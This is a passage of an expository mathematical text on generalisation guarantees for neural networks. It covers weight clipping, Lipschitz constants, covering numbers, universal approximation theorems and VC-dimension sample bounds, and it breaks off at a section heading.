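# Weight clipping, Lipschitz hypothesis classes and uniform generalisation guarantees for neural networks

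## Lipschitz functions, covering numbers and uniform guarantees

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. Training searches for values that make the function fit a set of examples, in the hope that it will also fit new cases. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to guarantee that it will. One of its standard approaches for neural networks starts by requiring every weight and bias to lie between −B and B, where B is the weight range. Weight clipping enforces this restriction during training by resetting every number outside the interval to the nearest endpoint after each step.

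Clipping a network's weights makes the network a Lipschitz function, meaning that its output can change only at a bounded rate as its input changes. A short argument then gives a bound on the difference between a network's performance in training and its performance on new data, and this bound holds for every network the restriction allows. How useful the bound is, and what drawbacks the restriction has, depends on a few definitions and a discouraging classical result about smooth functions.

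### The learning problem

In their textbook, Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the example of someone who wants to predict how good a coffee will taste from its acidity, price, roast and origin. The taster has rated m coffees. Each example is a pair (x, y), with x the description and y the rating, and the theory assumes that the pairs come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. (This is doubtful even for coffee, since people buy what they like and what the shop stocks.) A loss function scores a prediction f(x) against the true y, with 0 for a perfect answer. Two averages of the loss matter:

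- the training error, the average loss of f on the m examples;
- the true error, the expected loss of f on a fresh example from the same distribution.

The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. Only the training error can be computed from the training data, so any guarantee about error on new data requires a bound on the gap.

A learning method chooses a function from a hypothesis class, the set of functions open to it. Suppose the training error and true error of every function in the class differ by at most Δ, and the method picks the function f̂ with the lowest training error. For any other function g in the class, the true error of f̂ is at most its training error plus Δ. That is at most the training error of g plus Δ, which is at most the true error of g plus 2Δ. So the true error of f̂ is within 2Δ of the lowest in the class. This excess, which comes from choosing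 on a finite sample, is the estimation error. The approximation error is how much worse the best function in the class is than the best function of any kind. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error and usually raises Δ.

Δ can hold for every distribution, even a lopsided one. Petersen and Zech explain why with the example of a taster who never buys coffee costing less than a euro. He learns nothing about cheap coffee, but he will hardly ever drink any, so his mistakes about it barely count.

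### From one function to a thousand

For a single function fixed before the data arrive, the gap is easy to control. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the training error is an average of m independent numbers in that range, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average lands far from its expected value:

P(|true error − training error| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

With 10,000 examples, the gap of this one function is below 0.014 with 95% confidence.

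Training picks the function after seeing the data, so its training error can be far below its true error. For example, a function that stores the training examples in a lookup table and guesses elsewhere has zero training error, but its true error is that of a guess. This can also happen without memorising. If 1,000 classifiers answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions by coin flips, each has a true error of one half, but the best will typically get about 66 right. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each classifier separately but does not apply to the winner, because the winner was chosen using the same sample. A uniform guarantee avoids this problem by bounding the gap between training and true error for all functions in the class at once, so it holds for whichever function the method picks, however it chooses.

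For a finite class of N functions the proof takes two lines. Some function has a gap larger than t only if the first does, or the second does, and so on, and the probability of such an "or" is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). The chance of any failure is therefore at most 2N exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

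gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ) for every function in the class.

With N = 1,000 functions, n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/(2n)) = √((6.91 + 3.69)/20,000) ≈ 0.023. With a million functions it rises only to 0.030, because it depends on the logarithm of the class size, so the argument still works for very large classes.

The guarantee for finite classes does not extend to infinite ones, and the networks of one architecture form an infinite class because a weight can take any real value. Counting parameters instead of functions does not fix this. Petersen and Zech give a classifier with a single parameter w that answers "yes" when sin(wx) ≥ 0 and "no" otherwise. If w is unbounded, then for any n there are n points on which this class can produce all 2ⁿ possible labellings, so it can fit even random labels on those points perfectly. Bounding w changes this,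 although there is still only one parameter. If w lies between 0 and B and x between 0 and 1, then sin(wx) changes sign at most B/π times at each point as w varies, so the number of possible labellings of n points grows only in proportion to n.

### Covering an infinite class

The union bound is loose when functions resemble one another, because it counts each function's failure probability separately, even though the guarantee will hold or fail for near-copies together. A cover avoids this by using a finite list of functions such that every function in the class stays within a chosen distance ε of the same function on the list at every allowed input. The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list.

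A guarantee for the list extends to the whole class. Suppose that changing a prediction by ε changes the loss by at most ε, and take any f in the class with its neighbour on the list. Swapping one for the other moves the true error by at most ε and the training error by at most ε, so the two gaps differ by at most 2ε. Applying the finite bound to the list gives

gap ≤ 2ε + √( (ln N(ε) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ) for every function in the class.

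Petersen and Zech prove a version of this with ε tied to the sample size. A smaller ε reduces the first term but lengthens the list, so the best choice balances the two terms.

A simple example is the class of functions f(x) = wx, with w and x both between −1 and 1. Two of these functions differ by at most the difference between their weights, so a hundred evenly spaced values of w are enough to cover the class at ε = 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the gap is then at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 for all infinitely many functions in the class.

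The logarithm of the covering number is the entropy of the class, which the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov introduced around 1960. In base two, it is the least number of bits needed to identify a member of the class to accuracy ε, as *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) explains. The bound uses the natural logarithm, in which one bit is about 0.69.

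### Networks, and two senses of Lipschitz

In a fully connected network, every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the activation. L is the number of hidden layers, and P is the number of parameters, including both weights and biases. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has L = 2 and P = 1,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 11,301.

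A function f is Lipschitz in its input, with constant Λ, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Λ · (distance from x to x′) for all inputs x and x′,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest Λ for which this holds. The number depends on how one measures distance. The sum of d coordinates has constant √d in ordinary Euclidean distance and constant d if distance means the largest change in any single coordinate. Constants multiply when functions feed into one another: the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the values for common activations, with 1 for ReLU and ¼ for the S-shaped sigmoid, for which earlier work had reported 1. Because of the multiplication such corrections add up. Five layers of sigmoids contribute a factor of about one thousandth, where the older figure would give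 one.

A family of functions is Lipschitz in its parameters if a small change in the weights changes the output, at every allowed input, by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This neither implies nor follows from being Lipschitz in the input. For example, let f(x) equal w when x is above ½ and zero otherwise. Moving w by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01, but f jumps at x = ½ whenever w is nonzero. If f(x) instead equals the fractional part of w for every x, then f is constant in x, but its output falls from nearly 1 to 0 as w increases past a whole number.

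Clipped networks have both properties. For activations that, like ReLU, do not magnify differences and map zero to zero, Petersen and Zech show that a network with weight range B ≥ 1 and at most D units in any layer, inputs and outputs included, has

- Lipschitz constant in the input at most (BD)^(L+1);
- Lipschitz constant in the parameters at most P(2BD)^L, for inputs between −1 and 1,

where both measure distance by the largest change in a single coordinate. For the network with 11,301 parameters and B = 1 these come to a million and about 450 million. They are ceilings for the worst permitted weights, and a trained network may be far below them.

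The input constant limits how quickly each function's output can change with its input. The parameter constant limits how many essentially different functions the weights can produce, so a fine enough grid of weight settings gives a cover. In one dimension, the input constant alone would be enough, because a function that cannot change quickly is easy to estimate from samples.

### The entropy of all Lipschitz functions

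Consider every function on the d-dimensional unit cube that has Lipschitz constant at most Λ and stays between −Λ and Λ, whether or not any network computes it. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov found upper and lower bounds on its entropy, which von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, restate for general spaces. For fixed d the entropy grows like

(Λ/ε)^d.

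The upper bound comes from cutting the cube into small cells and recording roughly how the function rises or falls from each cell to the next. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate and Λ = 1, the bound is (1/ε)^d bits plus a few more for the starting value.

The lower bound applies to every cover, however it is chosen. Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, proves it with small "hat" functions, and a variant with hats pointing both up and down gives a sharper bound. For ε = 0.1, the variant uses grid points 0.25 apart, five along each axis and 5^d in all. Each point has a cone-shaped hat of height 0.125, pointing either up or down. The hats do not overlap, and every combination of directions gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Two combinations that disagree at some grid point differ there by 0.25, so no single function lies within 0.1 of both.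 The cover therefore needs a separate function for each of the 2^(5^d) combinations.

The table gives both bounds for Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and the number of examples needed for the guarantee to bring the gap down to 0.3 at 95% confidence. A gap of 0.3 is a weak guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1.

| Input dimension d | Bits needed, at least | Bits that suffice | Examples that suffice for a gap of 0.3 |
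|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 720 |
| 2 | 25 | 105 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,005 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion | 350 billion |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 pixel image) | about 10^548 | about 10^784 | about 10^785 |

In ten dimensions, the formula (Λ/ε)^d gives 10^10, the upper end of the range. Even at the lower end, the same calculation would require more than 300 million examples. Doubling Λ in ten dimensions multiplies the entropy by about a thousand.

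Covering arguments give only upper bounds on the gap, but some functions in the class do have a gap that large. Suppose the data are uniformly distributed over the ten-dimensional unit cube, the correct label is always 0, and there are a million training examples. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training point. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and zero training error. The region within 0.1 of a training point is a cube of side 0.2 and volume 0.2^10, so all million regions together fill at most about a tenth of the space. On the other nine tenths, f is wrong by more than 0.1, so its true error is at least 0.09. The same construction in 784 dimensions has a true error above 0.4.

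Von Luxburg and Bousquet study the largest difference, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, between a function's averages on two independent samples of n points. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this difference shrinks like n^(−1/d), and they note that the rate cannot be improved. In ten dimensions, reducing the difference tenfold therefore requires ten billion times as much data.

Classes of Lipschitz functions are small only in low dimension, and *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) builds a model on this fact. The model predicts with a weighted sum of K functions, each represented by a separate deep network and each depending, once training has settled, on essentially one input feature. As a result, the number of examples the model needs grows in proportion to K and to the square of the Lipschitz constant, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend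 on how many parameters the deep networks have. However, the model can represent an interaction between two features only as a sum of separate effects.

Assumptions about the data can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) studies data from Gaussian and some other well-behaved distributions, and measures error by the average squared difference instead of the worst case. A polynomial of degree k can then approximate any function of Lipschitz constant 1 with average squared error at most 1/(k+1), so the learner only has to estimate the polynomial's coefficients. Over a wide range of sample sizes n, the error is of order log d / log n, and the paper proves that no method does better by more than a constant factor. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples therefore grows as a power of d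 instead of exponentially, but halving the error still means squaring the number of examples. The result applies to two particular ways of fitting polynomials to data from these distributions, one of which requires knowing the distribution in advance. It therefore gives no uniform guarantee for a network trained by other means on data from an unknown distribution.

The entropy also limits what networks can represent. Lanthaler argues that a network whose weights occupy b bits of memory can represent at most 2^b different functions. If every Lipschitz function is within ε of one of these, they form a cover, so b must be at least the entropy, whatever the activation function. To come within 0.1 of every function with constant 1 in ten dimensions, a network therefore needs at least 9.8 million bits, or about 305,000 weights at 32 bits each. In 784 dimensions it would need some 10^548 bits, far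 more than any computer could store. Any network small enough to store can represent only a minute part of the Lipschitz class, and a guarantee for networks has to use this restriction.

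## 1989–1993: The universal approximation theorem and fully connected networks

Lanthaler's memory limit applies to networks of a fixed size. If the number of hidden units can grow as large as the target function requires, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. This property is called universal approximation. Between 1989 and 1993, several groups proved that fully connected networks have it, and the result has been a reason for choosing them ever since.

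### Which activation functions work

Networks without a hidden layer fail at some very simple tasks. Such a network applies one increasing activation to one weighted sum of its inputs, so its output is constant along parallel lines. Suppose it should output 1 at two opposite corners of a square and 0 at the other two. Pinkus's survey *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999) shows that the network will be wrong by at least ½ at one or more corners, whatever its weights.

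With one hidden layer of n units, a network computes

f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Here σ is the activation, w₁·x is the weighted sum of the inputs to the first unit, and b₁ is that unit's bias. The w's are the inner weights and the c's are the outer weights. All the theorems conclude that, for any continuous target on a closed, bounded region and any ε > 0, some choice of the number of units, weights and biases brings f within ε of the target everywhere in the region. The theorems differ in which activations they allow.

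Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for every continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞ but need not be monotone. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved it for every non-decreasing activation with the same limits, including discontinuous ones such as the step function, which is 0 up to a threshold and 1 beyond it.

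*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) showed that the activation does not need limits at either end. It only has to be continuous, bounded and not constant, so a sine wave works. If error is averaged over the inputs instead of measured at the worst point, the activation need not even be continuous.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) gave the exact condition for universal approximation. An activation that is continuous apart from occasional jumps is universal if and only if it is not a polynomial. To see why a polynomial activation fails, take σ(t) = t². Every hidden unit then computes a quadratic, and so does any sum of them. However wide the hidden layer is, the network's maximum error in approximating x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 is at least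 ¼.

ReLU is unbounded, so the earlier theorems do not cover it directly. But they apply to pairs of ReLU units, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, which makes the pair one sigmoidal unit. A network may also need biases to approximate some functions. Leshno and colleagues point out that sin(wx) without a bias is an odd function, meaning that it changes sign when x does, and no sum of odd functions can approximate cos(x).

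### Why the theorem is true

Cybenko argued by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function, a standard theorem of functional analysis would supply a nonzero weighting of the points in the region, with positive and negative weights allowed, under which every possible hidden unit averaged to zero. Multiplying a sigmoidal unit's inner weights and bias by a huge factor makes it nearly a step function, close to 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The weighting would therefore have to total zero on each side of every plane, which is possible only if it is zero everywhere, a contradiction.

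Leshno and colleagues offer a more constructive proof, which Pinkus streamlines:

1. Functions of one variable are enough. Sums of waves such as cos(a·x) approximate any continuous function of several variables, and each wave depends only on the single number a·x. Networks that can imitate each wave can therefore imitate the sum.
2. Take a smooth activation and two units whose inner weights differ by a small h. The network (σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b))/h approaches the derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b). At w = 0 this is x times a constant.
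3. Repeating the step k times gives x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. Because σ is not a polynomial, some bias b makes that derivative nonzero, and dividing by it leaves x^k.
4. Networks can thus approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial. Weierstrass had proved in 1885 that polynomials approximate any continuous function on a closed interval.
5. An activation with a corner or a jump, such as ReLU, needs one more step. Averaging many slightly shifted copies of it gives a smooth function that is itself nearly a network, and the argument above applies to that.

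The proof can be run by hand for x². The softplus function ln(1 + e^t) is a smooth relative of ReLU whose second derivative at 0 is ¼. With h = 0.1, the three-unit network

400σ(0.1x) − 800σ(0) + 400σ(−0.1x)

stays within 0.0005 of x² for all x between −1 and 1. Taking h = 0.01 cuts the error a hundredfold, but the outer weights rise a hundredfold as well, to 40,000 and 80,000. Pinkus notes that k + 1 smooth units suffice in this way for every polynomial of degree k, to any accuracy. Cybenko's proof lets the inner weights grow without limit and this one the outer weights, and a weight range B would forbid both.

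### From the theorem to the architecture

When the target function is unknown, the hypothesis class should not exclude it, because more data cannot reduce approximation error. Fully connected networks, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function. On this argument, they are a safe choice. Hornik and colleagues concluded in 1989 that failures must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. In 1991 Hornik credited the multilayer architecture itself with "the potential of being universal learning machines".

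Universal approximation is a reasonable minimum requirement for a general-purpose method. Pinkus observes that a model without this property cannot approximate a large class of functions, however it is trained. This rules out networks with no hidden layer and one-hidden-layer networks with polynomial activations.

Universal approximation is a weak reason to prefer one method over others that also have this property. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) splits the excess error of a trained network into the approximation error, the estimation error, and the error from training that fails to find the best fit to the examples. The theorem concerns only the approximation error, and guarantees that it can be made small only when the network's width is unlimited.

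How much width is needed is a question the four papers leave open. Cybenko suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", and the entropy calculation for Lipschitz functions supports him. (Barron soon found a class of functions that needs far fewer units.)

Networks of a fixed width usually lack the universal approximation property. *Approximation of Functions by Perceptron Networks with Bounded Number of Hidden Units* (Kůrková, 1994) shows that networks with a fixed number of step units can approximate to any accuracy only the functions they compute exactly, apart from differences on a set of zero volume. No finite number of step units in one hidden layer computes the function that is 1 inside a square and 0 outside, so approximating it more and more accurately requires more and more units.

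With smooth units, by contrast, there may be no best network of a given width. Let s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic sigmoid. As n grows, the two-unit network n·s(x + 1/n) − n·s(x) comes as close as desired to the bell-shaped derivative of s, an example Kůrková takes from Girosi and Poggio. No two-unit network equals the bell exactly, so none is best for this target, and training toward it would increase the outer weights without limit. Kůrková proves that bounding the weights as well as the width makes the class compact, so some network in it attains the lowest possible error. Compactness also means that finitely many networks cover the class at every accuracy ε, as the covering argument for a uniform guarantee requires.

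Without a limit on width, fully connected networks are universal approximators, and a class with that property cannot have a uniform generalisation guarantee. Hornik and colleagues prove that a network with m hidden units can take any values at m distinct points, so it can fit m random labels as easily as m correct ones. For every training set, some network therefore has zero training error but is wrong almost everywhere else, and its generalisation gap can be close to the maximum at any sample size. Hornik and colleagues were aware of this danger and pointed to schemes in which the number of hidden units grows with the number of examples, slowly enough to avoid overfitting. They expected to derive the permitted growth rate from the entropy of Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov.

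### Other architectures and the number of examples

Some other architectures are universal too. In a convolutional network, each unit depends on only a patch of the input, and the same weights, called a filter, are used at every position. The patch can be the whole input, in which case each filter is an ordinary hidden unit. Convolutional networks with filters that large therefore include the fully connected networks with one hidden layer, so the theorem applies to them too. Mathematicians have also proved universal approximation for deep convolutional networks with small filters, and for transformers, the architecture of today's language models.

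Some convolutional networks are deliberately not universal approximators. If the last layer adds up its inputs over all positions, an image and a shifted copy of it (with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other) produce the same output. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025) recalls the standard fact that functions which all give the same output for two particular inputs cannot approximate, to arbitrary accuracy, a function that gives them different outputs. Tasks where position is irrelevant, such as recognising a cat anywhere in a picture, do not need the functions that are lost.

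The architectures differ much more in the number of examples they need. Li, Zhang and Arora found tasks on which the number of examples a fully connected network needs, under gradient descent, grows as the square of the number that suffices for a convolutional one, according to Mori and Weber's *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026). The cause is a symmetry of fully connected training, which *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) uses to prove lower bounds on learning. If every input vector is rotated in the same way and the first layer's weights are rotated to match, the network's outputs do not change, and the later steps of gradient descent are the same except for the rotation. So if the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, training works exactly as well on rotated data as on the original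 data.

Shuffling pixels is one such rotation. If we apply the same shuffle to every image in a collection, the pictures look like static, but a fully connected network will learn to classify them as well as before. The network therefore makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. More generally, it must distinguish the true target from all its rotated versions using data alone. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, about 307,000 for a 28 × 28 image, which gives a rough idea of where a quadratic gap comes from.

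Weight clipping breaks the symmetry under rotations but not under shuffles. With B = 0.1, the weights (0.1, 0.1) are allowed, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.14, 0), and clipping cuts the first weight back to 0.1. Lower bounds that rely on all rotations therefore do not carry over directly to clipped networks. Shuffling the pixels only reorders the weights, so a clipped fully connected network has no more built-in information about how the pixels are arranged than an unclipped one.

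Later work has tried to identify which feature of convolution gives it an advantage over full connectivity. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach, 2020) argues that it is locality, the restriction to small patches. The paper constructs problems that convolutional networks solve efficiently by gradient descent but that are hard to learn with a fully connected network of polynomial size. The difficulty is computational, so a universal approximation theorem does not resolve it.

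To isolate the effect of weight sharing, researchers use locally connected networks, in which each unit sees a patch but has its own weights. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) considers inputs made of k patches, only one of which carries the signal. According to Mori and Weber, a locally connected network needs about k times as many examples as a convolutional one in this setting. They find an exact version of this factor in their own model, where a small convolutional network generates the labels, and a convolutional and a locally connected network learn to imitate it from a stream of random inputs with P positions. If the positions are statistically independent, the convolutional learner follows the same path as the locally connected one, P times faster.

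The advantage shrinks when the positions are correlated, as in photographs. With noisy labels and the same learning rate for both, the locally connected network has the lower final error. If each learning rate suits the length of training, the locally connected network has the lower error early on, and the convolutional network has the lower error later. So the better of these two similar architectures depends on the data and the length of training.

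Bounds on the generalisation gap lead to a similar conclusion. For networks with one hidden layer, *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) finds that local filters improve the guarantee but somewhat limit what the network can express. It also finds that weight sharing can help about as much when it doesn't correspond to a symmetry of the task as when it does.

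Fully connected networks still suit some problems. In the coffee example, acidity, price, roast and origin have no natural order, so a filter sliding across them would build in a false assumption. Fully connected networks can also learn structure from data. Mori and Weber cite work by Ingrosso and Goldt in which the statistics of the inputs caused localised filters to emerge in such networks during training. The good reason to use a fully connected network is that one knows of no structure to build in, and the universal approximation theorem does not provide that reason.

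### Bounded weights with unlimited width

Clipping the weights preserves universal approximation as long as the width is free, even though both proofs send some weights to infinity. The argument for ReLU is elementary. Since ReLU(at) = a·ReLU(t) for every positive a, we can move a factor from the inner weight to the outer weight without changing the function.

When B = 0.1, a hidden ReLU unit with inner weight 5 and outer weight 1 can be replaced by units whose weights are all in range. Lowering the inner weight to 0.1 and raising the outer weight to 50 leaves the function unchanged. The unit can then be split into 500 identical copies, each with outer weight 0.1, which together contribute 500 × 0.1 × ReLU(0.1x) = 50 × ReLU(0.1x) = ReLU(5x). The bias is also divided by 50, so any bias up to 5 fits too.

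In general, a unit with inner weight a and outer weight c needs ac/B² copies, rounded up. With one input, each unit can add at most B² = 0.01 to the slope, so any network with one hidden layer needs at least 500 units to reach a slope of 5. Deeper networks can need far fewer units, and mathematicians have since worked out how many fewer.

Universal approximation follows because Leshno's theorem provides a ReLU network close to the target, and copying its units brings its finitely many weights into range. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, and credit the idea to an answer on Mathematics Stack Exchange. They call an activation parameter-bounding if it remains universal when every weight and bias must stay below a given limit, and show that ReLU and the step function are parameter-bounding for every positive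 limit. Their version divides inner and outer weights by the same factor, so the unit above would become 2,500 units instead of 500.

Williams and colleagues show that clipped weights do not have to be trained. They draw all the weights at random from a bounded interval, freeze them, and train only the biases. If the hidden layer is wide enough, some of its units will by chance be close to those of a good network, and strongly negative biases switch the others off. The proof uses very large widths, but in experiments 32,000 hidden units were enough to match a fully trained network of the same size on most of seven image-classification tasks. The biases must be unconstrained, so the result does not apply to networks that also clip biases.

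Activations that lack ReLU's scaling property need a different, older argument. According to Kůrková, Stinchcombe and White proved in *Approximating and learning unknown mappings using multilayer feedforward networks with bounded weights* (1990) that universal approximation is possible with weights and biases below a constant that depends on the activation. Hornik extended this in 1993 to arbitrarily small constants.

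The derivative proof shows why this is possible. It uses only inner weights near zero and biases from any interval on which the activation is not a polynomial. Pinkus states this refinement as a corollary. Only the outer weights are large, and for any activation, replacing a unit with n copies divides its outer weight by n. With B = 0.1, the three softplus units that approximate x² become 4,000 + 8,000 + 4,000 = 16,000 units.

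Some condition on the activation near zero is necessary. For example, the activation max(0, t − 1) is a ReLU shifted right by one. If B = 0.1 and the network has one input between 0 and 1, the sum reaching a hidden unit is at most 0.2, so every hidden unit outputs zero and the network can output only constants. Leshno's theorem applies to this activation, but the approximation requires larger weights or biases.

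A proof that small weights suffice does not show that they should be used. Pinkus says of restricting a network to a minimal set of weights and biases that "such a strategy would be wrong." The x² example supports this. A network of 392 ReLU units, with all weights and biases within 0.1, comes within 0.0004 of x² by joining points on the curve 0.04 apart with straight lines. This is slightly closer than the 16,000 softplus units come.

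### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Clipping each weight is a different restriction from limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The 500 copies compute a function of slope 5, although none of their weights exceeds 0.1. With one input and n hidden ReLU units, clipping limits the slope to at most nB². For B = 0.1, this limit is 5 with 500 units and 500 with 50,000. Williams and colleagues make the same point about weight matrices, whose norms (measures of a matrix's overall size) still grow with the width when every entry is bounded.

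The square root function illustrates the difference, because it is continuous on [0, 1] but its slope grows without limit near 0. It rises by 4ε between 0 and 16ε², and a network within ε of it can differ from it by at most ε at each end. The network must therefore rise by at least 2ε over that interval, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/(8ε). For ε = 0.01 the constant must be at least 12.5, which requires at least 1,250 units in a network with one hidden layer and B = 0.1. The required width keeps growing as ε shrinks, but for every ε > 0 some clipped network is close enough.

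Suppose the Lipschitz constant itself is limited to 5 and the target is 10x on the same interval. The target rises by 10 and the network by at most 5, so they differ by at least 2.5 at one end or the other. Adding units or layers, or using larger weights, cannot bring the error below 2.5. The same calculation gives a minimum error for any function steeper than the limit, so networks with a fixed Lipschitz limit are not universal approximators.

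Clipping weights to [−0.1, 0.1] gives no uniform guarantee for networks of unlimited width, because they are still universal and can fit random labels. Clipping limits the generalisation gap only once the width and depth are fixed. Bounding the Lipschitz constant and the outputs instead gives a uniform guarantee for networks of every size at once, because they all belong to the same class of bounded Lipschitz functions, but this guarantee is useful in practice only in low dimension.

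## Early 1990s: How a bounded weight range gives a uniform guarantee

The earliest uniform guarantees for networks of fixed width and depth depended on the number of weights but not on their size. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) studied threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. Its method does not carry over to units with continuous outputs, such as ReLU. In the early 1990s, proofs based on covering numbers extended the guarantees to these units by using a bound on the range of the weights. The resulting guarantee depends heavily on the number of weights and only slightly on their range.

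### Counting labellings

A network that answers yes or no labels each of m points. Its weights have infinitely many settings, but m points have only 2^m possible labellings, and a network of modest size can produce only a small fraction of those.

Baum and Haussler count them one unit at a time. A threshold unit with k inputs has k + 1 adjustable numbers, and on m points (with m above k + 1) it can produce at most (em/(k + 1))^(k+1) labellings, where e is about 2.718. Each labelling by the first unit fixes the signals it sends on. For each of them the next unit therefore receives m definite inputs, and the same kind of limit applies to it. Multiplying the limits for all N units of a network with P parameters gives at most

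(eNm/P)^P labellings.

For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units each and one output has 220 + 420 + 21 = 661 parameters and 41 units. On a million points it can produce at most about 2^11,500 of the 2^1,000,000 possible labellings.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Baum and Haussler show that for threshold networks it is below 2P log₂(eN), which is just under 9,000 for the network with 661 parameters.

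They then use the count to work out how many training examples are enough. Let r be the acceptable error rate. If a network classifies a fraction 1 − r/2 of its m training examples correctly, and m is at least (32P/r) ln(32N/r), then it will almost certainly classify a fraction 1 − r of new examples correctly. With 10 inputs, a single hidden layer of 20 units and r = 10%, the network has 241 weights and the formula gives 680,000 examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too large. Without it and the logarithm, the formula is P/r, which here is ten examples per weight, or 2,410 in total. The engineer Bernard Widrow had suggested the same rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it worked fairly well in practice.

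The number of examples has to grow with the number of weights, at least for the least favourable data. Two threshold units can pick out a thin slice of space between two parallel planes. In ten dimensions, such a slice can contain any ten points of a set and exclude the rest, provided that no plane through ten of the points contains an eleventh. Twenty hidden units make ten slices, which can together contain any 100 of the points. Among 200 points, the rarer label occurs at most 100 times, so the network can produce every labelling of them. Its VC dimension is therefore at least 200, not far below its number of weights, 241. A general theorem then implies that for every learning method there is some distribution on which 60 examples are too few to reach an error rate of 10% reliably. The number of examples needed in the worst case is between 60 and 680,000, and both bounds grow roughly in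 proportion to the number of weights.

None of these results involves the size of the weights, and for threshold units it cannot matter. Dividing a unit's weights and threshold by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged, so any threshold network can be rescaled to fit any weight range.

### From labels to real numbers

Counting fails when units have continuous outputs. Even for a single input, a sigmoid unit can send infinitely many values to the next layer, depending on its weights, so the next unit's possible inputs no longer form a finite list. Baum and Haussler's proof did not cover sigmoid networks, though they conjectured that similar bounds would hold.

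In 1992, Haussler's *Decision theoretic generalizations of the PAC model* extended the theory from yes-or-no functions to functions with values in any set. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error.) Haussler replaced exact counting with covering numbers, so that two functions count as one if their outputs are close enough.

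Haussler's covers only have to approximate the functions on a finite set of points. The proof uses a second sample of m examples. If a function's training error is far from its true error, at least half the time its average loss on the second sample is close to the true error, and therefore far from the training error. So it is enough to bound the chance that some function performs very differently on the two halves of a set of 2m examples. For this bound, two functions count as close if they nearly agree on those 2m points, even if they differ elsewhere.

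Haussler bounded the size of such covers for every distribution using the pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension is the largest n for which we can choose n points, and a height at each, so that functions in the class pass above and below the heights in all 2^n patterns. For straight lines f(x) = ax + b it is 2. With three points, if one line passes above the outer two heights and below the middle one, no line can pass below the outer two and above the middle one.

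Anthony and Bartlett's textbook *Neural Network Learning* (1999) gave these methods their standard form, including a cover for networks whose layers are Lipschitz. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, restate it for sigmoid networks. On m points, a network with P parameters, T layers of weights and one output has a cover at distance ε with at most

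(2emP·V^T / (ε(V − 1)))^P members.

Here V, which must exceed 1, is the largest row sum in any layer after the first. A row sum is the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering one unit. The first-layer weights need no limit, because a sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1 and the cover only has to work on m points.

If the first layer's weights are also bounded, a simpler proof uses a grid of weight settings to cover the class on all allowed inputs at once, and needs no second sample.

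### How far a change in the input can spread

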